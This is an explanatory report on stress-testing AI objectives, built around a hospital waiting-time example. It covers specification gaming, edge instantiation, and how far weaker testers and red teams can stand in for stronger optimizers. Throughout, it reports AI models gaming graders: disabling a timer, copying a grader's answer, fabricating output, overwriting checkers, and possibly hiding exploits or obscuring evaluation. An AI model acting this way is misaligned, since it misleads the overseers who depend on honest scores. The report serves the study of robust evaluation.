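# Can Today's Testers Stand In for a Stronger Future Optimizer? Stress-Testing AI Objectives

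## What it means to stress-test an objective

Stress-testing an objective means searching for ways to score well on it that its designers would reject, before an AI system pursues it in earnest. This is necessary because designers build most AI systems by writing down a rule, a reward or a set of tests, then using training or search to find whatever scores well on it. If something can score well without serving the designers' purpose, a good enough search tends to find it.

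An *objective* is the rule, reward or test that gives each option a score. An *optimizer* is anything that searches for options with high scores, such as a clerk trying out rosters on paper, a program that checks every possible roster, or a language model working on a task. A *maximizer* of an objective is an option with the highest score on it, though many writers use the word for the agent that looks for such an option, which is an optimizer here. An *exploit* is an option that scores highly but that the designers would reject.

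That last definition is close to how researchers now use the terms "specification gaming" and "reward hacking". Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. They built eight settings where such gaming was possible, and every frontier model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. In one setting, the model had to complete a batch of tasks, one of which came as an empty file, and a short program checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, read the program's code and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

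Whether the designers intended an option is an unreliable test of whether it is an exploit, though. In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Wolf-Brenner discusses the Go program AlphaGo, which stunned the champion Lee Sedol with its 37th move in the second game of the match it won against him. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play that move about once in 10,000 times. The programmers cannot have intended that particular move, yet nobody would call it a failure. Wolf-Brenner suspects that writers on the subject confuse "unintended" with "unanticipated". The wording "would reject" avoids this confusion, because an option counts as an exploit if the designers would turn it down once they understood it, whether or not they anticipated it.

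### A hospital and its waiting times

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to run scheduling in its emergency department and scores it on recorded waiting time, with shorter waits scoring higher. The system has four options. The numbers are invented, and "worth" is an option's value to the hospital, on the same scale as the score, as the managers would judge it if they understood all its consequences.

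| Option | Score | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Add a nurse | 60 | 60 |
| Reorder the queue by need | 75 | 70 |
| Register patients only when a doctor is free | 100 | 10 |
| Alter the clock of the records system | 120 | 0 |

An optimizer that knows only about the nurse and the queue reorders the queue. This scores 75 and is worth 70 to the hospital, so the objective looks sound. An optimizer that also knows about late registration leaves patients unregistered in the corridor until a doctor is ready for them. The score rises to 100, but the worth to the hospital drops to 10. If the optimizer can tamper with the clock, the score rises to 120 and the worth drops to zero. A weak search can therefore make a bad objective look good. None of the people testing the objective has thought of the clock, which matters later.

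Nobody at the hospital has written down the right-hand column. If they had, they would score the system on that. But the managers can usually look at a particular option and say whether they would accept it.

Real hospitals have done much the same. In 2009 New Zealand's government set a target that 95% of emergency patients should be admitted, discharged or transferred within six hours. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals, using six years of records and 68 interviews. Staff at all four described "clock-stopping", which meant recording patients as gone while they were still in the department. The records support this. If times were recorded accurately, about a tenth of the stays logged at 360 to 369 minutes should be exactly 360 minutes, the last minute that met the target. At one hospital the share reached 24%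 in 2011. England had a similar target some years earlier, and hospitals there commonly delayed registering patients by keeping them in ambulances, so that the clock would start later.

Two details of the New Zealand study carry over to AI systems. First, patients benefited from the target within about eighteen months, and gaming intensified afterwards, as hospitals opened short-stay units where staff could put patients who were close to the time limit. The objective had not changed, but the people pursuing it had more options. Second, nobody outside the hospitals verified the recorded times, and Tenbensel and colleagues regard gaming as an inevitable result of that design. Similar gaming had already happened in England, so the fault in New Zealand was not a failure to imagine the exploit.

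### Why the highest-scoring option tends to be odd

The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry he last edited in 2016, that what happens to the hospital is the usual case. On many kinds of problem, he says, the highest-scoring option lies at an extreme edge of the space of possible solutions. When someone writes a scoring rule meant to favour an ordinary outcome, the option that scores best is a very strange instance of that outcome, or no instance of it at all. His standard illustration is an early proposal by Bill Hibbard to train AI systems to make people smile. Yudkowsky replied that the highest-scoring outcome would be a universe packed with microscopic smiley faces, because more faces fit if each one is smaller.

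The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) explained the mechanism in *Of myths and moonshine*. When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, a system optimizing it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. The system changes these variables because doing so improves its score on the objective, as when making each smile smaller allows it to make more smiles.

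The waiting-time score works the same way. A patient arrives at time *a*, the front desk registers her at time *r*, and a doctor sees her at time *t*. Her real wait is *t* − *a*, but the recorded wait is *t* − *r*, which ignores when she arrived. If she arrives at 9:00 and sees a doctor at 12:00, registering her at 9:05 gives a recorded wait of two hours and 55 minutes, and registering her at 12:00 gives a recorded wait of zero. To make *t* earlier, the hospital has to find more doctors or use them better, whereas making *r* later takes almost no effort. A search for the smallest *t* − *r* therefore leads to registration at *r* = *t*, and the patient still waits three hours. If a score of 100 means a recorded wait of zero, late registration gives the highest score possible with an accurate clock. Someone who can alter the clock can push the score past 100 by making the records show that the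 doctor saw the patient before she registered.

Yudkowsky's larger claim is that simple patches do not fix this, because each patch rules out one extreme and the new highest-scoring option is another extreme. In his version of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the designers ask a machine to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop because more water scores higher. The designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it uses its 50 kilograms to build other machines, which move the water. They then give the full score for four buckets and no extra credit beyond that. The machine keeps refilling the cauldron because doing so raises the probability that it is full from 99.9% to 99.99%.

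These are thought experiments, and Yudkowsky calls the resistance to patches a hypothesis. He bases it on two premises. The first, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that a highly capable system will not adopt its designers' purposes just because it is capable. The second is that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down in full. If a formula did capture them, maximizing it would produce exactly what people wanted. How well a patch holds also depends on what the optimizer can do. If the hospital starts the clock when a patient comes through the door, the patch fully works against an optimizer that cannot alter the clock, and reordering the queue is again the highest-scoring action. The patch changes nothing for an optimizer that can alter the clock, because altering it was already the highest-scoring action.

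### The option nobody listed

A related idea concerns the list of options in the designer's head. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, from the online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote on AI alignment, sets it out in symbols. Let *U* be the objective and *V* the designers' own standard of what is good. A designer considers a set of options *N*, finds that π₁ has the highest expected *U* in it, sees that π₁ is also good by *V*, and concludes that building an optimizer for *U* is a fine idea. The optimizer, however, searches a larger set *M*. That set contains π₁ and also an option π₀ that the designer never considered, with

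E[*U* | π₀] > E[*U* | π₁] and E[*V* | π₀] far below E[*V* | π₁].

In the hospital example, *N* includes the nurse and the queue, π₁ is reordering the queue, and π₀ is altering the clock. Altering the clock scores 120 by *U* and 0 by *V*, while reordering the queue scores 75 by *U* and 70 by *V*.

Arbital's historical case is a 2009 talk by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. He proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing the data from its senses, and expected this to motivate science and art, since both find patterns in what looked patternless. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, suggested an option that would score higher and was not in Schmidhuber's *N*. The system could build devices that encrypt long runs of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. The data look random until the key arrives and then compress to almost nothing, so every key brings an enormous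 gain.

An edge instantiation is not always unforeseen. Late registration is an edge instantiation because it pushes a free variable to its limit, but a careful tester might well foresee it. The clock is an unforeseen maximum whatever its shape, because nobody had listed it. Yudkowsky classifies edge instantiation as a special case of the unforeseen maximum, and the unforeseen maximum as a kind of perverse instantiation, a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom used the term for cases where an AI meets the criteria of its goal in a way that goes against what the programmers intended, for example by paralysing people's faces into permanent smiles. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* notes that the idea appeared long before in stories about genies and King Midas.

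In the guide's summary, Bostrom grants the common objection that a system clever enough to do this would also know what its programmers meant, but says its goal would still be the smiles. Recent models support his answer on a small scale. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast routine for graphics chips. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3's routine disabled the grading program's timer and returned the correct answer that the grader had already computed. Disabling the timer closely resembles altering the hospital's clock. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, METR told o3 to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, and o3 still planned an exploit in 95% of 20 attempts, against 80% without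 the instruction. With only 20 attempts per prompt, that difference means little, but the instruction did not help.

### What a tester does, and why the tester is weaker

A tester takes the objective as given and plays the part of the optimizer, thinking up options and working out how each would score. The tester examines the options that score higher than what the designers had in mind and asks the designers whether they would accept each one. At the hospital, a tester might be a nurse who spends an afternoon on the task, a current language model, or a program that runs through combinations of settings.

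Suppose the tester thinks of late registration, which scores 100. The managers reject it, and this one example is enough to show that the objective needs repair, so they start the clock at the door instead. The tester searches again. If nothing else turns up, the reordered queue is again the best option on the tester's list, and the tester reports a clean result, meaning that the search found no exploit. The hospital then switches on a system with access to the records software, and the system alters the clock. A tester who misses late registration too will report a clean result at the outset, and the managers can't tell from that report whether their objective is sound or the hospital is about to get an outcome worth 10 or 0.

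There are ordinary reasons to expect testers to miss solutions. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests that people look for solutions they would themselves want. Someone trying to open a stuck jar never thinks of dynamite. A manager who asks how a system might cut waiting times will likewise list staff, beds and triage. People also tend to stop once they see that an option helps the score, without asking whether another helps it more. Arbital offers this as armchair psychology and raises the objection that chess players have no trouble finding the moves their opponents would like best. So people can search for ways to achieve a goal they don't share, though this takes deliberate effort and may work less well when the goal is alien.

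The number of options is a separate difficulty. Wolf-Brenner imagines a mouse in a maze that can combine three possible actions into sequences of up to ten, and puts the number of combinations at "well over 500". Counting every ordered sequence gives 88,572. A hospital scheduling system has far more than three actions, and the tester may not know that some of them exist.

METR tried out its tasks on people and AI agents beforehand, partly to make the tasks robust to cheating, but newer models still found ways to cheat. On the task of writing fast graphics routines, an early version of o3 overwrote the grader's timer or copied the grader's answer in 6 of 24 runs. The people METR paid to attempt its tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did, though a few cheated more simply by starting their clocks late. Some of these people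 may have noticed ways to cheat and chosen not to use them, so their record is poor evidence of what a determined human tester could find.

Testing with planted exploits also has a limit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose exploits that take little ability to carry out, so that they could test weak and strong models in the same settings. They warn that this may cause them to miss more complex behaviour in the strongest models. Their suite measures how readily a model uses a known exploit, so it does not address the hospital's problem, which is an exploit that nobody knows about.

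Some of the gap between tester and system is intentional. The hospital wants a scheduling system because it expects the system to find schedules its own staff would not, but a system that searches further than the staff can follow will reach more bad options as well as more good ones. Designers may also be writing an objective for a system that nobody has built yet, while testers have to work with the people and programs available today.

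This report calls the tester available now the *surrogate*, and the stronger system that will one day pursue the objective the *target optimizer*. It asks when a surrogate's failure to find an exploit is good evidence that the target optimizer will not find one either. The answer depends partly on whether a weak checker can establish what the maximizer of an objective is without being able to find it unaided, and partly on how many exploits use actions that the surrogate does not know exist. The report also asks what the hospital's managers may claim, after an honest search that found nothing, about a system that searches better than their testers did.

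## When a weaker tester can stand in for a stronger optimizer

An optimizer's *reach* is the set of options that it can represent and find within its resources. Some options in the target optimizer's reach are exploits, and the surrogate will usually miss a few of them. The *surrogate-optimizer gap* is the set of exploits that the target would find, *X*ₜ, minus the set that the surrogate finds, *X*ₛ. At the hospital, a scheduling system with access to the records software would find both late registration and the altered clock. A nurse who tests the objective for an afternoon finds only late registration, so the gap contains one exploit, the altered clock.

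The exploits an optimizer finds depend on its habits as well as its strength. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) describes training a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second model judging whether its answers were correct. Such judges accept some worthless answers, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before training, the researchers multiplied how often the small model produced each worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs, and it began with the answer that had the highest product in all 12. That answer was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs. A tester who studies only the judge's weak points would therefore often expect the wrong exploit. The evidence is limited to one small model and 14 known types of worthless answer.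 The model almost never gave these answers naturally, so the researchers mixed them into its earlier training.

The nurse and the scheduling system differ in the same way. The nurse thinks of late registration because she has seen patients waiting in corridors, but the scheduling system writes to the records all day and may come across the clock first.

### What the surrogate has to find

A surrogate can be useful even if it is weaker than the target. The managers want to be able to infer that if the surrogate finds no exploit, the target won't either. For a single test, that inference is safe if the surrogate finds at least one exploit whenever the target would find any.

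However, managers repair the objective after each find and test it again, so the requirement has to hold for every repaired version. The nurse meets it on the first test, when she finds late registration, but not on the second, when only the altered clock is left. Since repairs could leave any one kind of exploit as the only kind remaining, the surrogate must be able to find an example of each kind that the target would find.

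The stand-in condition is therefore that whenever the target would find an exploit, the surrogate finds one of the same kind. Two exploits are of the same kind if the designers' repair for one would also rule out the other. The derivation assumes that repairs do not create new exploits. If they do, the surrogate has to cover those as well.

The surrogate doesn't have to be as strong as the target, or find the same exploit. Suppose the nurse notices that a receptionist can edit one patient's registration time by hand, which raises the score to perhaps 80. Altering the clock would raise it to 120, but she has no idea how anyone would do that. If the managers respond by taking all times from a device that the scheduling system cannot write to, they rule out both exploits. The clock exploit is still in the gap, but it no longer raises the score. If they only forbid receptionists to edit times,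 altering the clock would still work.

Whether exploits are of the same kind thus depends on the repair. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026) describes a task in which an AI agent has to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed the automatic check without doing the work by installing empty packages with the right names, launching a dummy process with the expected name, or replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the right answer. Inspecting the packages more closely would stop only the first exploit. A check that took a real screenshot at each resolution would probably stop all three.

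The stronger optimizer overall may also not be the one that finds an exploit. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) gives an example with three worthless outputs, all equally likely at the start, where the objective rewards only the second. One optimizer can change its behaviour a great deal, but only towards the first output. Another can only raise the probability of the second output from a third to 0.40. By a standard measure, the second optimizer moves about a twentieth as far, yet it exploits the objective more. A weak surrogate that starts close to an exploit may find it sooner than a strong one that starts elsewhere.

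### Three reasons a surrogate misses an exploit

A surrogate may know that an option exists but run out of time or computing power before trying it. In Wahi's second example, a system has five possible outputs, and the objective gives its highest score to one worth only 0.10 on the true scale. The system produces that output once in 200 attempts. An optimizer draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. With one draw, the average true quality is 0.31, and with eight it rises to about 0.68. With a thousand draws, the optimizer almost always finds the bad output, and true quality falls to about 0.10. A tester limited to eight draws would conclude that the objective works well. The hospital equivalent is a tester who knows that registration times are adjustable but has time to try only 50 of several thousand combinations of settings. More time or computing power would help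 that tester.

More searching doesn't help a tester whose list of possible actions leaves out the exploit. The nurse can try every roster and still miss the exploit that uses the clock, because she doesn't know that the system can change it. She needs a better environment model, for example a list from the IT department of everything the system's account can read and write. Zeng and colleagues gave their weaker attacking model the source code of the automatic checker so that it could target particular defects. Even a list based on good documentation may be incomplete. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases where optimizers exploited bugs in physics simulators and even people's willingness to help.

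A surrogate can also find an exploit without recognizing it as bad. Suppose the tester tries late registration, sees recorded waits fall to zero, and describes the change to the managers as "registration at the point of care". They approve it. More searching would only give them more options to approve. To catch the exploit, someone has to follow patients from arrival until they see a doctor and measure the actual wait.

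Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe an AI agent that had to produce a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any list of a given length. Its network was correct, used only 60 comparisons and received full marks. The record of its work showed that it had reproduced a published solution without any independent search, which the network alone could not have revealed. Shao and colleagues therefore ask whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether the score overstates the agent's ability as a result. They answer by comparing the intended task, the record of the agent's actions, the submitted work and the record of the score.

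After an incident, a hospital could choose a remedy by asking whether the exploit was on the tester's list of actions, whether the tester tried it, and who approved it. If the managers had approved late registration, paying for more search would waste money.

### Why finding an exploit proves more than finding none

A single exploit is enough to refute an objective. It does not matter whether a nurse, a powerful AI system or a random search produced it, because anyone can score the option and show it to the managers. The claim that the target will find no exploit covers every option within its reach. A failed search supports that claim only to the extent that the searcher would have found an exploit if one existed, so the amount of support can be calculated from the searcher's chances of finding one.

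Designers need to confirm that what the tester found is an exploit. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), an automated attacker tried to pass the tests on 49 programming tasks without properly fixing the bugs. It passed on 14, but on three of those its supposed exploits matched the official fix line for line or differed from it only trivially, so it had really cheated on 11.

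A confirmed exploit shows that the objective is faulty, but it does not prove that the target will use that exploit. Wahi shows that if one optimizer can represent everything another can, the worst exploit available to the first is at least as bad as the worst available to the second. The first may still fail to find its worst exploit, because a larger set of options takes longer to search. Designers would be unwise to rely on that failure, since they want the target because it searches well.

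### From "found nothing" to "will find nothing"

The philosopher John Danaher summarized the optimistic view that rigorous tests in a constrained environment should ensure that an AI system poses no existential risk. Arbital's *Context disaster* discusses this view at length. The narrower inference, that an objective is safe from exploits because testers found none, needs five premises, and each is open to objection.

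1. The surrogate searched in earnest and reported everything it found. People may notice a way to cheat and keep quiet about it, and so may a model that has some reason to hide it. Yudkowsky's reply to Danaher compares a con man who hands over five-dollar bills on Tuesday so that he can steal billions on Wednesday. An honest person would hand over the bills too, so they tell the recipient almost nothing. In the same way, a surrogate that hides exploits and one that finds none both report a clean result.

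2. The managers recognized every exploit they saw. They may have approved late registration under a pleasant name.

3. The target will work under the conditions of the test, with no actions that the surrogate lacked. Arbital compares the two situations to barrels: draws from one barrel give no statistical guarantee about a different one. Systems gain new tools and permissions after testing, and tasks change. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), some models never cheated on the standard tasks but did cheat on harder versions. Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the check whenever the tasks, agents or evaluators change.

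4. Under those conditions, the stand-in condition holds. The objection is that a stronger optimizer may find exploits of kinds that no weaker one finds. *Context disaster* suggests that designers who remove only the strange options visible to a weak system will systematically miss those that appear when the space of options is wider.

5. The target will not interfere with the scoring. A strong enough optimizer might find it worthwhile to make the evaluator less reliable.

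If these premises all hold, a clean result means the target won't find an exploit. Any exploit it found would also be an exploit under the test conditions and the same scoring, so the surrogate would have found one of the same kind and reported it, and the managers would have recognized it. If any premise fails, the target may find an exploit despite the clean result. Careful testers can do something about honesty, recognition and test conditions. The stand-in condition is harder to establish, because nobody can watch the target search before it exists.

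### Whether exploits come in families

The case for weaker testers is that exploits may come in families, so that finding an easy one can lead to a repair that also stops the difficult ones. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) collects 3,632 attempts in which AI agents, prompted to look for shortcuts, got past the checks on command-line tasks without doing the work. A few broad categories cover them all, and one, "hollow-implementation", applies to 2,243, or about 62%. The categories probably overstate how much the exploits have in common, since two hollow implementations on different tasks may get past quite different checks and need separate repairs.

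There is also evidence that a tendency to cheat generalizes across tasks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on examples of low-stakes cheating. The models then cheated in new ways in new environments. But this doesn't show that someone who saw the low-stakes examples could have predicted the later exploits. A tester needs to be able to predict them, or at least to prompt a repair that stops them.

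The most direct support comes from Zeng and colleagues, who had a weaker model attack automatic checkers while another process repaired them. The repairs reduced how often stronger models cheated successfully, but those models still often succeeded when they could read the checker's code.

One of their tasks, which asked for a bug fix in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why a single round of repair may not be enough. The attacker disabled a comparison function that the checker relied on. The repair process wrote a replacement, and the attacker overwrote that too. Once the comparisons were inside the checker itself, the attacker made up answers, skipped tests and ended the program early, and each trick led to another repair. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, then failed in all three attempts to cheat the final checker, but succeeded in all three against a version that had received only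 one repair, based on attacks collected in advance. Three attempts per version is very few, but on this task the weaker attacker found enough kinds of exploit by attacking again after each repair.

The argument against relying on a weaker tester is that blocking one exploit can leave others open, as with the three ways to fake the virtual display. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues simulated how societies close loopholes, adding patches as a model found ways around rules on subjects such as drug patents and credit cards. When they extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five environments, scores in most of them peaked early, but the number of loopholes kept growing throughout. Many later exploits worked the same way as earlier ones and only looked more compliant with the wording of the patches.

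That result is less damaging to weaker testers than it seems. The early exploits had already revealed the mechanism, and the patches failed because they addressed only its visible form. If the hospital's managers ban "late registration" by name, the system may start calling it "deferred intake", even though the tester did the job properly. The fake display shows the opposite problem, because someone who knew only about the fake packages would have had no reason to think of the other two tricks. Existing experiments support using weaker testers across the modest gaps between current models, but they can't show whether a much stronger optimizer would find kinds of exploit that no current tester has seen.

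### A conjectured threshold

The premise that the target leaves the scoring alone may fail only once the target is strong enough. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use an economic model in which an agent divides limited resources among different aspects of its work. They prove that if the evaluation covers only some aspects, the agent will neglect the others. They conjecture that above some level of capability, *B*\*, the agent also uses some of its resources to make its work harder to evaluate. They call behaviour below this threshold the Goodhart regime and behaviour above it the Campbell regime, after two scholars who described similar effects in social science.

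The argument relies on diminishing returns. An agent with a small budget gains a lot from extra spending on the work, so it spends everything there. As the budget grows, extra spending adds less, and at some point the agent gains more from confusing the evaluator. The evaluation then covers less of the work. A close example would be a scheduling system that moved patients between so many units that no auditor could reconstruct when their waits began. The altered hospital clock is not an example, because Wang and Huang do not mean tampering with the evaluator's code.

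Wang and Huang call this a conjecture. It assumes that evaluation covers no more of an agent's work as the agent becomes more capable, which they consider plausible but open to doubt. They also have not shown in general that the net benefit of confusing the evaluator rises steadily with the budget. If it doesn't, the benefit might turn positive, then negative, then positive again, and there would be no single threshold.

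No experiment has yet tested the idea. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold-like pattern in visible cheating on coding tasks as models grew larger, but only in one environment, and the models were cheating an evaluator, not wearing it down. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from the rates at which different models cheat.

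If the conjecture is right, a surrogate below the threshold has no incentive to confuse the evaluator, so testers who simply let it pursue a high score will not see that behaviour, however long they run the test. They could instead instruct the surrogate to make its work as hard to evaluate as possible. That would supply the missing incentive, but a weak surrogate may not be able to do it well.

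## Human red teams as testers

A *red team* is a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find faults before others do. AI companies already ask human red teams to probe their models before release, mainly to see whether users could get harmful answers from them. Red teams can also test an objective.

### What people notice and what they miss

The main advantage of human testers is that they know what the designers meant. A search program at the hospital uses only the score, so if it finds that registering patients late shortens recorded waits, it will report an excellent result. A nurse who sees recorded waits fall to zero will ask where the patients are. She can judge an option without a written rule, though a pleasant name for it might still mislead her.

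Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that human testers found some ways past models' safeguards that automated testing does not naturally produce, and that these work on many models. Conversely, automated search with access to a model's inner workings finds unnatural but highly effective inputs that people often miss.

The hospital system has a similar option. It could re-register every waiting patient once a minute, so that no recorded wait ever exceeded a minute. A nurse listing ways to cheat would probably not consider this, because no receptionist could keep it up, but software could do it easily. Starting the clock when patients arrive would prevent both this and late registration, but only by luck, since nobody had thought of the exploit.

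Human testers are also expensive. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes manual red teaming as slow, dependent on skilled staff and extensive planning, and still able to miss possible attacks. A nurse may have one afternoon to test an objective that the scheduling system will pursue continuously.

Adding testers helps less if they all think alike. If ten testers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting the altered clock, all ten will miss it only about once in a thousand tests. But if all ten are nurses who don't know that the system can write to the clock, they will miss it every time. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a study of past red-teaming exercises, found that each exercise covered only a limited set of vulnerabilities, and that subject experts may find different problems from crowdworkers. For the hospital,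 one nurse and one database administrator would probably make a better team than ten nurses.

Red teams' findings also depend on their access. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team's failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low, because faults often evade teams with limited access or resources. Testers who can use only the hospital's scheduling screen can't discover what the system's account can do to the records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack programs consistently get harmful behaviour out of frontier systems, but that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities and have particular difficulty where several AI agents interact.

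### How success falls as the target improves

Panfilov and colleagues wanted to know how well human testers would do as the models they attack become more capable than the testers. They used language models in place of people so that they could measure attackers and targets on the same scale, the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. They removed the safety training from 22 models, so that these would not refuse the work, and had them attack 29 target models in more than 600 pairings. The attackers used four existing methods that imitate human testers. In each pairing, the attacker tried to get the target to comply with 50 harmful requests, with about 25 attempts at each, and a separate model judged whether any attempt had worked.

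Averaged over all targets, an attacker's success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Against any single target, success followed an S-shaped curve in the *capability gap*, the difference between the attacker's ability and the target's. Attackers well ahead of the target nearly always succeeded, attackers far behind it seldom did, and success changed quickly in between. If *a* is the attacker's exam score and *t* the target's, the middle curve across targets is

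logit(success) = 1.73 × [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] − 0.79, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The logit turns a proportion between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value, which makes the S-curve a straight line.

To forecast how people would do, Panfilov and colleagues assumed a human attacker who would score 0.898 on the exam and never improve. The formula then gives these success rates:

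| Target's exam score | Predicted success of the human attacker |
|---|---|
| 0.62 | 89% |
| 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 11% |
| 0.98 | 2% |

The curve has good support for models attacking models. The researchers fitted it to one family of targets, Qwen2.5, and it closely matched results on the strongest commercial models in the study, which they had left out of the fit. The exceptions were four early Llama models from Meta, which resisted attacks much better than their exam scores implied. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, so the exam score is only a rough measure of a model's resistance to attack.

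The forecast for people is much less certain, because no people took part and their score of 0.898 is assumed. People also learn and carry a trick from one request to the next, which the four automated methods do not fully imitate. Panfilov and colleagues found that a stronger attack method shifts the curve, so attackers can succeed across a wider gap. The logit also stretches the top of the scale, so going from 0.95 to 0.98 widens the gap as much as going from 0.62 to 0.81. A few wrongly marked exam questions could therefore noticeably change the forecast for a very strong target.

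### Why an objective is a different kind of target

The targets in these experiments were models that resisted attack. Weaker attackers fail against a more capable model largely because it is better at detecting a user's real intent and following its safety rules. An objective under test, however, is a fixed rule. It does not become harder to exploit when the hospital buys a better scheduling system, so a nurse who would have found the late-registration exploit last year will still find it.

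The nurse's test also loses value because a better scheduling system finds more exploits while she finds the same ones, which widens the surrogate-optimizer gap. The experiments measured a different gap, between the attacker and its target, so the hospital can't use the S-curve to estimate what share of the system's exploits she will find.

The result that more capable attackers do better probably carries over to searching for exploits in a rule, which also takes knowledge and ingenuity. But the kind of ability that matters may differ. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores on social-science subjects such as psychology, and Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion. Persuasion has no effect on a program that subtracts one recorded time from another. It might help if a language model does the scoring, as with the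 mathematics judge that accepted a lone opening bracket, because such a judge can misread an answer much as a target model can misread a request.

Another of their results suggests a way to use human judgment more efficiently. Each attacker had a helper model that rated its attempts during the search. A better helper improved the choice of the single best attempt, but made almost no difference to whether at least one of the 25 attempts succeeded. So poor judgment during the search may matter little, provided a good judge reviews every attempt afterwards. At the hospital, a program could generate options all week and the nurse could spend her afternoon reviewing them.

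### Comparing one red team's results with another's

Suppose the hospital's testers found an exploit in 6 of 40 attempts last year and in 2 of 40 this year, after the managers repaired the objective. The managers want to know whether the objective has improved. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons often fail, but that they are sound if the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

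The first condition fails if one team has more chances than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported that its own method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The new method had 392 tries at each request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the older method had one try. A request that works 1% of the time on a single try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The difference between 89% and 31% is therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

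The second condition fails if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on different systems. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues construct, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's answers. But the judge tends to miss harmful answers from one system and to flag harmless ones from the other, so it reports harmful-answer rates of 46% and 60%. The requests can also be flawed. In one large evaluation, only one of the ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics clearly broke the provider's policy.

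Panfilov and colleagues avoided the first problem by giving every pairing the same requests and almost the same number of attempts. They used one judge throughout, but it may have made different errors on different targets, so the second problem could remain. The hospital's managers would need to keep hours, tools and the definition of an exploit constant from year to year. Even then, if last year's exploits are gone and the same testers are looking for new ones, a lower count may only mean that the testers have run out of ideas.

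None of this affects the value of a single confirmed exploit. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which produces an example of bad behaviour without trying to measure how common it is.

### How well human-checked evaluators held up

People also review scoring rules by reading them and asking whether they reward the right things. Two well-known benchmarks (sets of problems for measuring AI ability) show how much careful reviewers can miss.

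SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model's code scores on a problem only if it passes every one of that problem's tests, so the tests are the objective. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company built the set in 2024 from 1,699 problems in an older benchmark. Three expert engineers independently reviewed each problem, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, it audited 138 of these that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). That rate does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model struggled with, but those 82 problems alone make up 16% of the 500.

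Most of these faults gave low scores to work the designers would accept, rather than creating exploits. In 49 of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed. In 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. These errors are like the hospital scoring the reordered queue at 20 instead of 75. An optimizer might then choose a worse option because it scores higher.

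Strict tests can also reward memory rather than skill. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning shows that it remembered the project's release notes, which mentioned an option that the tests required but the problem description did not spell out. Its code was acceptable, but the score overstated its programming ability, as it did for the agent that copied a published sorting network.

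OpenAI audited problems that models kept failing. Such an audit can find tests that wrongly reject good work, but it will usually overlook tests that wrongly accept bad work, because models pass them. It is therefore poor evidence about how many exploits remain in the benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the news site NeuronFeed reports that the company later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

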